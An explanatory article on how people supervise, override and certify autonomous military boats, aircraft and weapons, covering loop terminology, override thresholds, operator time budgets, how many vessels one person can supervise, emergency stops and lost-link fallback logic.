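# Human Intervention and Assurance in Autonomous Military and Naval Systems

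## What it means to intervene in an autonomous platform

Autonomous military platforms are vessels, aircraft and weapons that do part of their work without continuous human control. Onboard computers hold a course, avoid traffic, search an area or, in some weapons, pick out a target and fire at it. People remain responsible for what these machines do and usually keep some means of intervening, such as a radio command, a stop button or a boat that can tow a vessel home. Armed forces are buying more of these machines and reorganising around them. In October 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported on the Pentagon's first deadlines for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

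The main type of uncrewed platform at sea is the uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a boat or ship with nobody aboard that operates under remote control, autonomously or both. Uncrewed underwater vehicles do similar work below the surface, but operators have more trouble communicating with them because radio barely penetrates seawater. Uncrewed aircraft range from loitering munitions, small drones that circle until a target appears and then dive on it, to jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters. The oldest systems in this group are automatic air-defence weapons such as Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact.

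Engineers usually separate automation from autonomy. *Generating certification evidence for the certification of collision avoidance* (Costello and Xu, 2023) reserves automation for well-defined tasks with predetermined responses, such as keeping course and speed. An autonomous system can also respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that such a system may follow an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". This makes it harder to supervise. If an autopilot leaves its course, something is wrong, but an autonomous boat that does so may have either a fault or a good reason, such as a hazard that the operator has missed.

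Several people may be able to intervene. The remote operator works from a control centre, which under the British guide can be ashore or afloat, so one warship can control the boats around it. During trials, a safety observer with a separate stop control often rides on board or follows in another boat. A commander above them authorises the mission and any use of force. On a crewed US warship, the officer on the bridge acts for the captain and has a standing order to call the captain when in doubt, but Costello and Xu note that an unmonitored vessel has no one to call.

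### Movement and force

A human can intervene in a platform's movement, to keep it from colliding, running aground or straying, or in its use of force, to stop a weapon from attacking something it should not. A machine can have a great deal of freedom in one and almost none in the other, though people often confuse the two. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, which are meant to fly largely by themselves while a human pilot flying with them oversees any use of force.

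Separate rules govern an autonomous platform's use of force and its movement. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers force and excludes unarmed platforms. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, regulates movement at sea. In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it announced a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, the MASS Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026 and is so far voluntary. The code covers cargo ships and exempts warships and naval auxiliaries. The U.S. directive therefore applies to an armed uncrewed boat's gun, but the IMO code does not apply to its steering, so its own navy has to set those rules. The British regulator does this by applying the international collision regulations to every autonomous system on the defence register that it classes as a vessel.

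The cautious choice also differs between weapons and moving platforms. Holding fire is usually safe, except when an incoming missile is seconds away. Stopping a platform may create another hazard, because a boat adrift in a shipping lane can cause the collision the operator was trying to prevent.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when the system waits for a human decision before it acts. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Out of the loop* means that nobody can intervene, or that nobody is following events closely enough to try. If the human does nothing, a system with a human on the loop will still act, but one with a human in the loop will not. Psychologists and engineers call on-the-loop work supervisory control, especially when one person monitors several machines.

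Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Costello and Xu count a person as in the loop only when that person is at the controls of the vessel. In writing about weapons, a person who only approves each target also counts as in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "on the loop" to the Pentagon's operator-supervised autonomous weapons and "in the loop" to its semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

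Under US policy, a weapon can be autonomous even with a person on the loop. Since 2012, the policy has defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The 2012 wording, reproduced in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, expressly included weapons that let a human override them. The 2023 revision, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), kept supervised weapons in the definition.

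Users may also let a system do less than it can. The U.S. Navy, for example, lists the Phalanx gun as able to search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, and then assess whether it has destroyed it. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that engineers created such guns to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. According to Horowitz, however, a human normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. Because the hardware is the same in both modes, the amount of human control over a Phalanx can't be determined from its specification and depends on the crew's orders and the position of a switch.

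Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would drop the loop vocabulary altogether. He argues that it falsely implies continuous oversight of each weapon, which even conventional missiles do not have, and he prefers to speak of the human judgement that authorises force beforehand. His argument is reasonable for a missile in its last minute of flight, but less persuasive for a boat on a three-week patrol, where it matters whether anyone can still intervene on day twelve. The terms remain useful as long as they refer to one function at one moment. For example, the same boat may have a human on the loop for steering and in the loop for firing.

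Ship regulators have had a similar problem with scales of autonomy. An earlier IMO study, to which the British guide still refers, sorted ships into four degrees:

1. a crewed ship with some automated processes and decision support;
2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

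The scale is easy to remember, but it gives one grade to a whole ship. IMO's MASS Code instead treats each function separately. Its definitions, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), set out "modes of operation" in which functions may be autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. The mode may change from one phase of a voyage to the next.

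Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, also grade each part of a warship separately, using a six-level scale borrowed from cars. At levels 0 to 2, the operator is in control and the automation helps. At level 3, the automation is in control and the operator must monitor it. At level 4, the automation runs alone in selected environments, and at level 5 it does so in all of them. They are most concerned about the step from level 2 to level 3, where the automation takes control, and they advise designers of highly autonomous warships to avoid levels 3 and 4 if possible. Cutting crew can create a level 3 job by accident, for instance when a designer automates two posts and leaves one person to watch both.

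### Kinds of intervention

An override is a human command that replaces or cancels what the system is doing or is about to do. The simplest override is refusing an engagement, which takes no piloting skill. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets by themselves, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Aborting an attack under way is harder because the weapon must still be able to receive the order and break off, which some weapons cannot do. Horowitz imagines a missile with AI targeting that nobody could overrule after launch.

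An operator can also change the mission, for example by setting a new route or a smaller search area, and let the machine carry on by itself. In a takeover, the operator steers or controls the system directly. (IMO uses "override" in this narrower sense.) A takeover demands the most of the operator, who needs a good picture of the surroundings and a connection fast enough for steering.

An emergency stop immediately cuts propulsion or another hazardous function. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so some uncrewed aircraft instead have flight termination, a command that deliberately ends the flight, for example by shutting down the engine over empty ground. This often destroys the aircraft. A gentler option is an ordered return, in which the operator tells the platform to go back to a set place and it makes its own way there. Some platforms do much the same without a command when they lose communication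 with the operator (a lost link).

Recovery covers both bringing a platform back under control and physically retrieving it after a fault, a lost link or capture. If no command works, someone has to retrieve the platform. The Ministry of Defence keeps a salvage team at high readiness for its property at sea. When the ministry issued its guide in 2024, it was still waiting for legal advice on whether an unresponsive autonomous vessel counts as a vessel or a piece of equipment for salvage purposes.

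### The five steps of an intervention

A remote intervention has five steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. Someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and transmit the command, and the platform then has to carry it out in time. The IMO divides a "control action" in nearly the same way, into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and implementing. On a crewed ship, the officer who decides is a few paces from the controls. Without a crew aboard, implementing becomes two separate problems, because the command may not reach the platform, or the platform may receive it and not act on it.

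Imagine a small uncrewed patrol boat guarding a harbour approach at night. It is travelling at 20 knots, about 10 metres a second, and an operator ashore is supervising it and three other boats. A wooden fishing boat lies 900 metres directly ahead with its engine and lights off. The patrol boat's radar picks up a faint echo, which the software classifies as waves.

No alarm sounds, because the software has detected nothing wrong. The operator takes 15 seconds to notice a dark shape on one of four camera feeds, and the boat covers 150 metres in that time. The operator needs another 20 seconds to understand what the shape is, since it might be a buoy or a reflection and the chart display shows clear water. Here the operator has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A turn might put the boat on the rocks beside the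 channel, so after another 10 seconds the operator chooses an emergency stop. The command takes 2 seconds to reach the boat, which has by then travelled 470 metres. The boat needs another 20 seconds and 100 metres to stop, and comes to rest 330 metres short of the fishing boat.

A delay of 33 seconds anywhere before the engines respond would use up the whole margin. The operator could be busy with another boat, or the radio could drop out. Video of the resulting collision would look the same in either case, but more staff would help with the first problem and a better antenna with the second.

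Suppose the patrol boat has a machine gun and its software labels the fishing boat hostile. If the gun needs the operator's approval, it will not fire while the radio link is broken. If the operator is only on the loop, the operator cannot veto the shot while the link is broken, and the gun fires unless its designers have made firing depend on a live connection.

Frizell and Weir worry most about the understanding step. They use the psychologist Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. This awareness takes time to build, yet automation tends to hand over control suddenly, in complicated conditions, to someone who has not been following the task and may be out of practice. On a warship, battle damage may cause the handover. They conclude that a successful rescue under such conditions is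 "perhaps not a realistic prospect".

The IMO's *MASS Code* sets a higher expectation. It says the people managing a ship's operations, on board or ashore, should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to do so. This is compatible with Frizell and Weir's position only if designers can provide that time. Frizell and Weir argue from human-factors principles and experience with cars, not from tests on warship crews, so their paper gives reason to doubt the IMO's assumption but does not refute it.

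### Assurance, certification and safety cases

Before such a boat goes to sea, somebody has to judge whether the five steps will work, and three terms describe how they do it. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions. For the patrol boat, the evidence might include several hundred test stops in different seas. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It would use those stops to support a larger claim, such as that one operator can keep four boats from hitting anything in this harbour, and it would have to account for the unlit wooden boat. Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets stated requirements and may operate within stated limits, such as this harbour, a top speed of 20 knots and no more than four boats to an operator.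 Certification does not always reflect the strength of the evidence, because an authority can grant a certificate on thin evidence and a well-tested prototype may not have one.

The evidence required depends on the risk. The Ministry of Defence expects more evidence as a vessel operates more independently and further from its controller. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* lists what an approval case under the code rests on, including hazard identification, operating limits, fallback arrangements and verification results. Navies have long experience of assembling such material for hulls and engines. A US warship, for instance, may need evidence that it can hold 32 knots for five minutes in a given sea state. Costello and Xu point out that captains instead qualify over about 15 years, as senior officers watch them make decisions and come to trust their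 judgement. Software that avoids collisions by itself is equipment that does part of the captain's job, and the US Navy had no approved process for certifying it when Costello and Xu wrote.

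## When an operator should take over: models and calculations

The operator of the patrol boat had to judge that the software was wrong and then stop the boat before it reached the fishing vessel. Models exist for both problems, and others estimate how many boats one person can supervise and how often an attempted intervention will succeed from start to finish. All of them use only school arithmetic. The figures in the worked examples are illustrative and don't describe any real vessel.

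### The override threshold

A needless stop can cause a collision, so an operator has to weigh the harm an override may do against the harm it may prevent. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) applies expected value to this kind of choice, weighting the benefit or harm of each outcome by its probability. The method helps decide whether a human or an automatic system should detect failures. An engineer using it has to know how often failures occur, how often the human and the automation would each miss one or raise a false alarm, and what right and wrong decisions are worth.

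The same reasoning gives a rule for a single override. Call the probability that the machine is wrong *p*. Let *b* be the loss that a correct override avoids and *c* the loss that a needless one causes. On average an override then saves *p* × *b* and costs (1 − *p*) × *c*, so it is worth making when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The fraction on the right is the override threshold. It depends only on the ratio between the two losses, so one can set it by deciding how many needless stops are worth making to prevent one wreck, without putting a price on a wrecked boat.

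If a collision during a harbour transit is nine times as bad as a needless stop, then *b* = 9, *c* = 1 and the threshold is 0.1. The operator should stop the boat when there is a 10% chance that the software is wrong, even though it is probably right. For a ship under missile attack with an automatic gun about to fire, an override means cancelling the shot, and cancelling a correct shot may lead to the loss of the ship. If *b* = 1 and *c* = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the operator should let the gun fire unless there is at least a 90% chance that firing is wrong.

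The missile example assumes that a mistaken shot does little damage. If the contact might be an airliner or a friendly aircraft, a correct override could save many lives, and with *b* and *c* both at 9 the threshold drops to 0.5. The same gun and software therefore need a different threshold near a civil air route than in the open ocean. The commander has to set the threshold beforehand, since nobody will weigh those losses sensibly in the last few seconds.

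Estimating *p* is harder than working out the threshold. The value of *p* after an alarm depends on how common real errors are. Suppose the boat's software misjudges one encounter in 100, and a separate alarm sounds for 90% of those errors but also for 5% of the encounters that the software handles correctly. In 10,000 encounters there would be 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so the chance that the software is wrong after an alarm would be 15%. That is above the harbour threshold, so the operator should stop the boat. If better software misjudges only one encounter in 1,000, the chance after an alarm is less than 2%, and the operator should look for another sign of trouble before stopping.

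So even with a good threshold, many stops are needless, about 85% in the first version of the example. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that the false-alarm rate rises when hazards are rare and designers also want few misses, and that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the automation's advice. An alarm set exactly by the calculation may therefore still work poorly in practice.

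The rule also assumes that the override works. If the operator would choose the wrong manoeuvre half the time, *b* falls from 9 to 4.5 and the harbour threshold rises to 0.18. An attempt may also fail altogether. *Flip-Team* (2026) models this case with a simulated system that a human controls better than the automation does, but at higher cost. The best policy was for the human rarely to attempt an override when it had a 40% chance of succeeding, but to take control almost immediately when the chance was 70%. Even failed attempts take attention, and an operator watching three other boats may not have enough.

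*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a similar-looking threshold from the costs of switching control between human and machine. If those costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5. But *p* in that paper is the human's inclination to override, not the probability that the machine is wrong, so a navy could not use the paper's numbers for the rule above.

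### The time budget

Often the operator can wait and collect more evidence, which improves the estimate of *p* but uses up time. The time available before the boat must begin to stop is

(detection distance − stopping distance) / closing speed.

Detection distance is how far away the hazard is when it first becomes visible to the operator, and closing speed is how fast that distance shrinks. Dividing detection distance by closing speed gives the time available, and all five steps of the intervention have to fit within that time.

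Suppose a boat travels at 20 knots (10.3 metres a second), can show its operator an obstacle 500 metres away and needs 60 metres to stop. It must begin to stop within 440 metres, which it covers in about 43 seconds. If the operator takes 12 seconds to notice the obstacle, 13 to understand it and 7 to decide, the radio link adds 2, and the boat's controls take 3 to act on the command, the total is 37 seconds, which leaves about 6 seconds to spare.

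At 40 knots, if the stopping distance stays at 60 metres, the operator has about 21 seconds and the same response comes 16 seconds too late. But with a constant braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the faster boat would need 240 metres to stop and its operator would have less than 13 seconds. Two boats meeting head-on at 20 knots each also close at 40 knots, and if only one stops, the other keeps approaching.

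The formula is most useful when rearranged to set limits before a mission. With a 37-second response and the same braking, this boat should not exceed about 22 knots. At 40 knots, its sensors would have to show the operator an obstacle about 1,000 metres away. In fog that cuts detection to 300 metres, it should slow to about 14 knots.

Planning around an average response time is unsafe. If responses average 37 seconds with a standard deviation of 10, more than a quarter will exceed a 43-second limit. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, use worst-case times instead. Their "response deadline" is the minimum time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. Their "maximum response time" is the longest an operator would need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The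 deadline must exceed the maximum response time. They suggest rough maximum response times of one minute for someone awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a crew who are asleep.

This rule works only if the automation can calculate its own deadline and call the operator in time. Where it cannot, Rødseth and colleagues would keep the operator close to the controls. That helps with a known limitation, such as a sensor that stops working in heavy rain, but not much with the unlit fishing boat. The software mistook the boat for waves, so it did not call the operator. The time available then runs from the moment the hazard could first be seen, and the operator may spend most of it looking at something else.

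Rødseth and colleagues think human supervision suits merchant ships better than cars, because most ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre. A small naval boat travelling at 40 knots near a coast has neither advantage.

### How many platforms one person can supervise

Navies hope to have one operator supervise several boats, and the usual starting point for working out how many is a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and on interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to put it right:

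fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each boat can run by itself for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can supervise six. After attending to one boat, the operator spends 10 minutes on the other five, and then the first needs attention again. This schedule keeps the operator busy for every minute of the watch, and it works only if the boats need attention one at a time, exactly 2 minutes apart.

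Real operators cannot keep that up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier findings that performance suffers significantly when people are busy for more than 70% of the time. In the example, that limit would allow four boats. Cummings and Mitchell also add a term for the time that a vehicle in trouble spends waiting:

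fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With 2 minutes of waiting, the answer falls from six boats to 3.5, or three in practice. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision aid. The 36% drop came with the most automated aid, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another aid warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost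 track of the drones, and they could not control all four effectively.

Only three people used each aid, and none of the 12 had operated real drones, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also present the corrected formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. For boats, the most important finding is how long vehicles waited before an operator noticed they needed help, because a faster control panel shortens interaction time but not this wait.

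The formula's inputs also depend on the number of robots it is meant to calculate. Olsen and Goodrich point out that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has more to remember. If supervising six boats lengthened each interaction from 2 minutes to 3, the original formula would allow only four. Users who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. A designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, but the robot may then be too slow to be useful.

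The number of drones one operator can handle also depends on what each intervention involves. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* restated the measure in terms of a robot's activity time and its interaction time, and *FleetScape* (2026) used that approach to choose the size of a drone fleet for a study. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. In pilot studies, an intervention took about 5 seconds for a take-off after charging, 38 for manual control and 51 for a new route. Dividing 263 by these times gives fleets of more than 50, about seven and about five drones respectively. A fleet sized for take-offs after charging would therefore be far too big for its operator if most drones needed manual control.

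Average workload does not show this kind of bunching. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would keep one operator busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages do not give an upper limit for simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Suppose four boats each need help one-sixth of the time, independently of one another. When one calls, there is a 42% chance that at least one other boat also needs help. The chance is probably higher at sea, where a squall or a fishing fleet can affect all four boats at once.

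Whether a delay in getting an operator's help matters depends on what the vehicle does while it waits. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators for automated road vehicles, found that people could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. The limits depended on how long a vehicle could go without attention and how many missed requests were acceptable. A boat that can hold its position in open water may be able to wait ten minutes for help, but a boat crossing a ferry route may need it in less than a minute.

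Claims that one person can supervise a very large fleet should be read with caution. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Commercial shipping is increasing the number of vessels per operator in much smaller steps. According to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, a Norwegian control centre won approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator that October. In February 2026 it began a trial with three, with crews still on board. IMO's MASS Code also suggests that regulators may need to review an approval for one ship when a control centre adds a second.

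### When one step fails

Even with enough time and few enough boats, an intervention can fail at any step. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances. Five steps that each work 95% of the time would all succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). Nearly one intervention in four would fail, although each step looks reliable when tested separately. To reach 95% overall, each step would have to work about 99% of the time. Making one step perfect while the other four stay at 95% raises the overall rate only to about 81%.

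Jamming breaks the assumption that the steps fail independently. It can cut the video the operator needs to notice a hazard, the data needed to understand it and the link that carries the command. If jamming lowered the chance of success at each of those three steps to 50% and left the other two at 95%, the chance of a successful intervention would fall to about 11%. A figure of 77% from trials without jamming would therefore not predict the chance of success near an enemy.

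Backups also help less when a single cause can disable them all. If two radio links each work 95% of the time and fail independently, both should fail only once in 400 attempts. But a jammer that covers both frequencies can block them at the same time, perhaps on every boat in the group. Under IMO's code, designers should plan for foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, mainly by using independent layers of protection. For a navy, those events include attacks by an opponent looking for a weakness that the layers share.

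### Why better automation can make rescue harder

The operator's reliability can also change. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation erodes the skills operators need to take over from it. The paper was mainly about industrial plants that run automatically until something abnormal happens and a person has to step in. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

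Knowledge of the current situation decays even faster. Bainbridge describes plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over at once has to act on minimal information. Closer monitoring does not fully solve this, because in the vigilance studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could keep watching a mostly unchanging display for only about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. An autopilot might use the rudder to compensate for a failing engine for an hour, until the rudder can turn no further and the operator must take over a boat that is already out of control.

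This could cancel out an improvement in software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software on a group of boats makes 100 dangerous errors a year and operators catch 77% of them, leaving 23. If an upgrade halves the errors to 50 but the operators, now out of practice, catch only half of those, 25 errors a year go uncorrected, two more than before. The upgrade reduces uncorrected errors only if operators still catch more than 54%. Bainbridge's argument, which draws on industrial experience and laboratory work and includes no measurements from boats, doesn't show that their performance would fall that far. But it is a good reason to test the operators again after the software improves.

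Bainbridge recommends keeping operators in practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. Training fast reactions requires a realistic simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. Frequent alarms would also give operators practice, but a navy is unlikely to want less reliable boats for that purpose. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training. This conflicts with the usual budget case for autonomy, which is that better software pays for itself by reducing the number and cost of operators.

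### Written triggers for taking over

An operator with 43 seconds cannot work through formulas. Staff can do the calculations beforehand and turn the results into written triggers, each of which ties something the operator can see to a particular action. For the boat in the time-budget example, the orders might read:

- In harbour, stop the boat if a camera shows an object ahead that the software is not tracking. Do not wait to identify it.
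- Keep below 22 knots when an operator's stop is the main protection against collision. Slow to 14 knots when visibility falls to 300 metres.
- If two boats need help at once, slow the others and pass one of the two to another operator.
- If the video freezes or lags badly, do not try to steer. Order a stop, or a return if stopping would leave the boat in traffic.

The harbour order comes from the low override threshold, and the speed limits come from the time budget. Such orders also save time. If a clear trigger cuts decision time from 7 seconds to 2, the operator's spare time rises from 6 seconds to 11.

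Other triggers can come from the platform. IMO's code lists situations in which an autonomous ship should alert its operators, including the loss of a backup, a critical system about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and a failure to enter a fallback state when one is needed. Under the code, a control station that handles several ships should also be able to transfer the alerts for selected ships to another station. A navy could attach an action to each of these alerts. It would still need triggers based on what the operator sees, for cases like the fishing boat where the software doesn't detect that anything is wrong.

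Orders should also specify when operators should leave the machine alone. Operators should not be the planned safeguard when responding would take them longer than the time available. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, less time than the boat's operator needed just to notice and understand an obstacle. For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge concluded that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Autonomous platforms likewise need automatic fallbacks for failures that develop too quickly for an operator to respond.

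Surprise alone is also a poor reason to intervene. If a boat leaves its planned course but stays within agreed limits, and there is time, the operator should look for the cause before intervening. If intervention is necessary, the operator should choose the least demanding option that will work. For example, slowing the boat may give the operator enough time to understand the situation before anyone has to steer.

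### Where the numbers have to come from

The models show which quantities matter and how they combine, but the values have to come from the same boats, operators and radio links that will be used on the mission. Cummings and Mitchell found that changing how often operators had to revise their plans substantially altered the waiting times, and they warn against applying specific results to other settings.

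Some of the measuring is straightforward. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a user more robots than anyone could manage and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. For response times, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024) tested people in simulated emergencies that allowed either 20 or 60 seconds. *SecODD* (2026), which deals with automated cyber defence, proposes estimating the probability of a qualified override within a time limit, using records of how quickly people acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was available and who was on call. A naval control centre could keep similar records for its boats.

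Other inputs will stay uncertain. The losses *b* and *c* depend partly on what a commander is willing to risk. The probability that the software is wrong depends on the conditions it encounters, and a log from peacetime harbours will contain few decoys and little jamming. Small errors in the inputs can change the answer. The boat at 20 knots had 6 seconds to spare, so if its operators take 45 seconds at four in the morning instead of 37, that speed is too high for them to take over in time.

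## How stops, takeovers and lost-link fallbacks are built

An operator usually orders an emergency stop because the boat's software is doing something wrong. If the command has to pass through that same software, the fault that made the stop necessary may also block it. Engineers therefore give the stop its own receiver, battery and wiring, and connect it directly to the engines or their fuel supply. In a common design, the engine runs only while an electrical signal holds a relay closed, so a broken wire or a flat battery stops the engine. If the stop instead needed a signal to shut the engine down, the same fault would disable the stop, and the crew might not notice until they needed it.

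Naval designs also separate the software that plans from the software that runs the machinery. Roa's *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels* describes this arrangement for US Navy vessels that may run for 30 days or more with nobody aboard. An autonomous control system decides where the vessel should go, and a machinery control system runs the engines, generators and steering. Roa, an engineering manager at Naval Sea Systems Command, puts the machinery functions in their own layer because messages on the ship's wider network can arrive late. A stop command sent straight to the machinery layer can work even if the planning software has crashed, but not if the machinery controller has crashed too, which is a good reason to have a hard-wired path as well.

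A second copy of the same controller is a weaker backup than it seems, because both copies contain the same software faults and can fail together. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where these shared faults are the main concern about simultaneous failures. The established defence is to use a backup of a different design, such as a relay, which has very little in common with a planning computer.

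The designer also has to decide what a stop does. Cutting the engines leaves a boat coasting, and a boat with waterjets also loses its steering, because it steers by directing the jet. Reverse thrust stops the boat sooner but needs a working engine. Roa wants the machinery control system to reset safety devices and restart engines automatically after a breakdown, since there is no crew to do it. That function could restart a boat that the operator is trying to keep still, unless the designer makes an exception for ordered stops.

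### Flight termination

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets out the current rules for stopping missiles, rockets and uncrewed aircraft in flight on US test ranges. Where a range requires a termination system, it must work independently of the vehicle's other systems and have its own power. No single failure may disable it or trigger it in a way that creates an unacceptable danger. Termination is irrevocable, and most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between command and action. The range's own safety staff normally operate the console, so the decision does not rest with the team testing the vehicle.

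The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning engineers should be 95% confident that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000. Showing this by testing whole systems would take 2,995 successes in a row, and a full test can destroy the vehicle. The Council instead considers the requirement met if the design follows its rules, the components pass their tests and the complete system passes its checks before flight. Engineers therefore infer the 0.999 from design analysis and component testing, and don't have to measure it in flight.

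It also leaves out the operator, who can miss the problem, misunderstand it or decide wrongly, however good the hardware is.

A navy could apply the rules on independence and single failures to boats almost unchanged. However, irrevocable termination is better suited to a missile heading for a town than to a patrol boat, which its owner will usually want to restart.

### Radio links and transfer of control

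Direct radio reaches roughly as far as the horizon. With one antenna 25 metres up at the control station and another 4 metres above the water on the boat, the link extends about 29 kilometres. Beyond that, the operator needs a relay or a satellite. A signal through a geostationary satellite, almost 36,000 kilometres above the equator, takes about a quarter of a second to reach the boat, and video takes as long to return. At 20 knots the boat covers 5 metres in that half-second, which matters little for a stop but makes close steering difficult. Satellites in low orbit cut the travel time to hundredths of a second, although the boat has to switch between them as they pass overhead. If the separate stop radio works only within line of sight, a boat beyond the horizon has no independent stop.

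Control may change hands several times in one voyage. Roa expects people to be on board when the vessel starts its engines, enters or leaves port and refuels at sea. In open water, a remote operator or the autonomy software takes over. A warship and a shore centre may also pass the boat between them, and then two operators may both think they have control, or each may think the other has it. A sound transfer would go like this:

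1. The receiving operator checks the link, the boat's condition and its orders.
2. The receiving station copies the boat's current speed and rudder settings, so that a lever in a different position does not cause a sudden change.
3. One operator offers control and the other accepts it.
4. The boat registers the new station and starts rejecting steering commands from the old one.
5. Both stations display the change once the boat has confirmed it.

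If the link drops during a transfer of control, the boat should keep the last controller it confirmed. A safety observer's emergency stop should work whichever station has control.

According to Roa's survey of standards, the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical rules for ships, requires every operator station to identify the system currently controlling a function. The term "autonomous" does not reliably indicate whether people can override a system, because the Bureau's definition of full autonomy allows an override, while DNV's guideline defines an autonomous function as one that people normally cannot override. A navy that orders a "fully autonomous" boat should therefore specify the override separately.

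### What a boat does when the link fails

Lost-link logic starts with a timer. The control station sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the boat restarts a countdown each time one arrives. If the countdown reaches zero, the boat treats the link as lost. The logic for a small patrol boat might then run as follows:

1. After 10 seconds without a heartbeat, slow down and make any weapon safe.
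2. For two minutes, try the backup radio and then the satellite link, while still avoiding traffic.
3. If neither works, go to a waiting area outside the shipping lanes and circle there for up to an hour, still trying to reconnect.
4. If the link has not returned by then, or fuel is down to what the trip home needs, go to a recovery point.
5. If the boat cannot navigate, anchor in shallow water or stop, show the lights of a disabled vessel and broadcast its position.

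A short timer causes false alarms. If the station sends one heartbeat a second and the radio loses 10% of them at random, a three-second timer would register a lost link about every 18 minutes, and a ten-second timer about once in 350 years. With the longer timer, a boat at 20 knots travels about 70 metres further before it reacts. Real losses come in bunches, because a wave or the boat's own mast can block the signal for several seconds, so engineers have to set the timer from recordings of the actual link.

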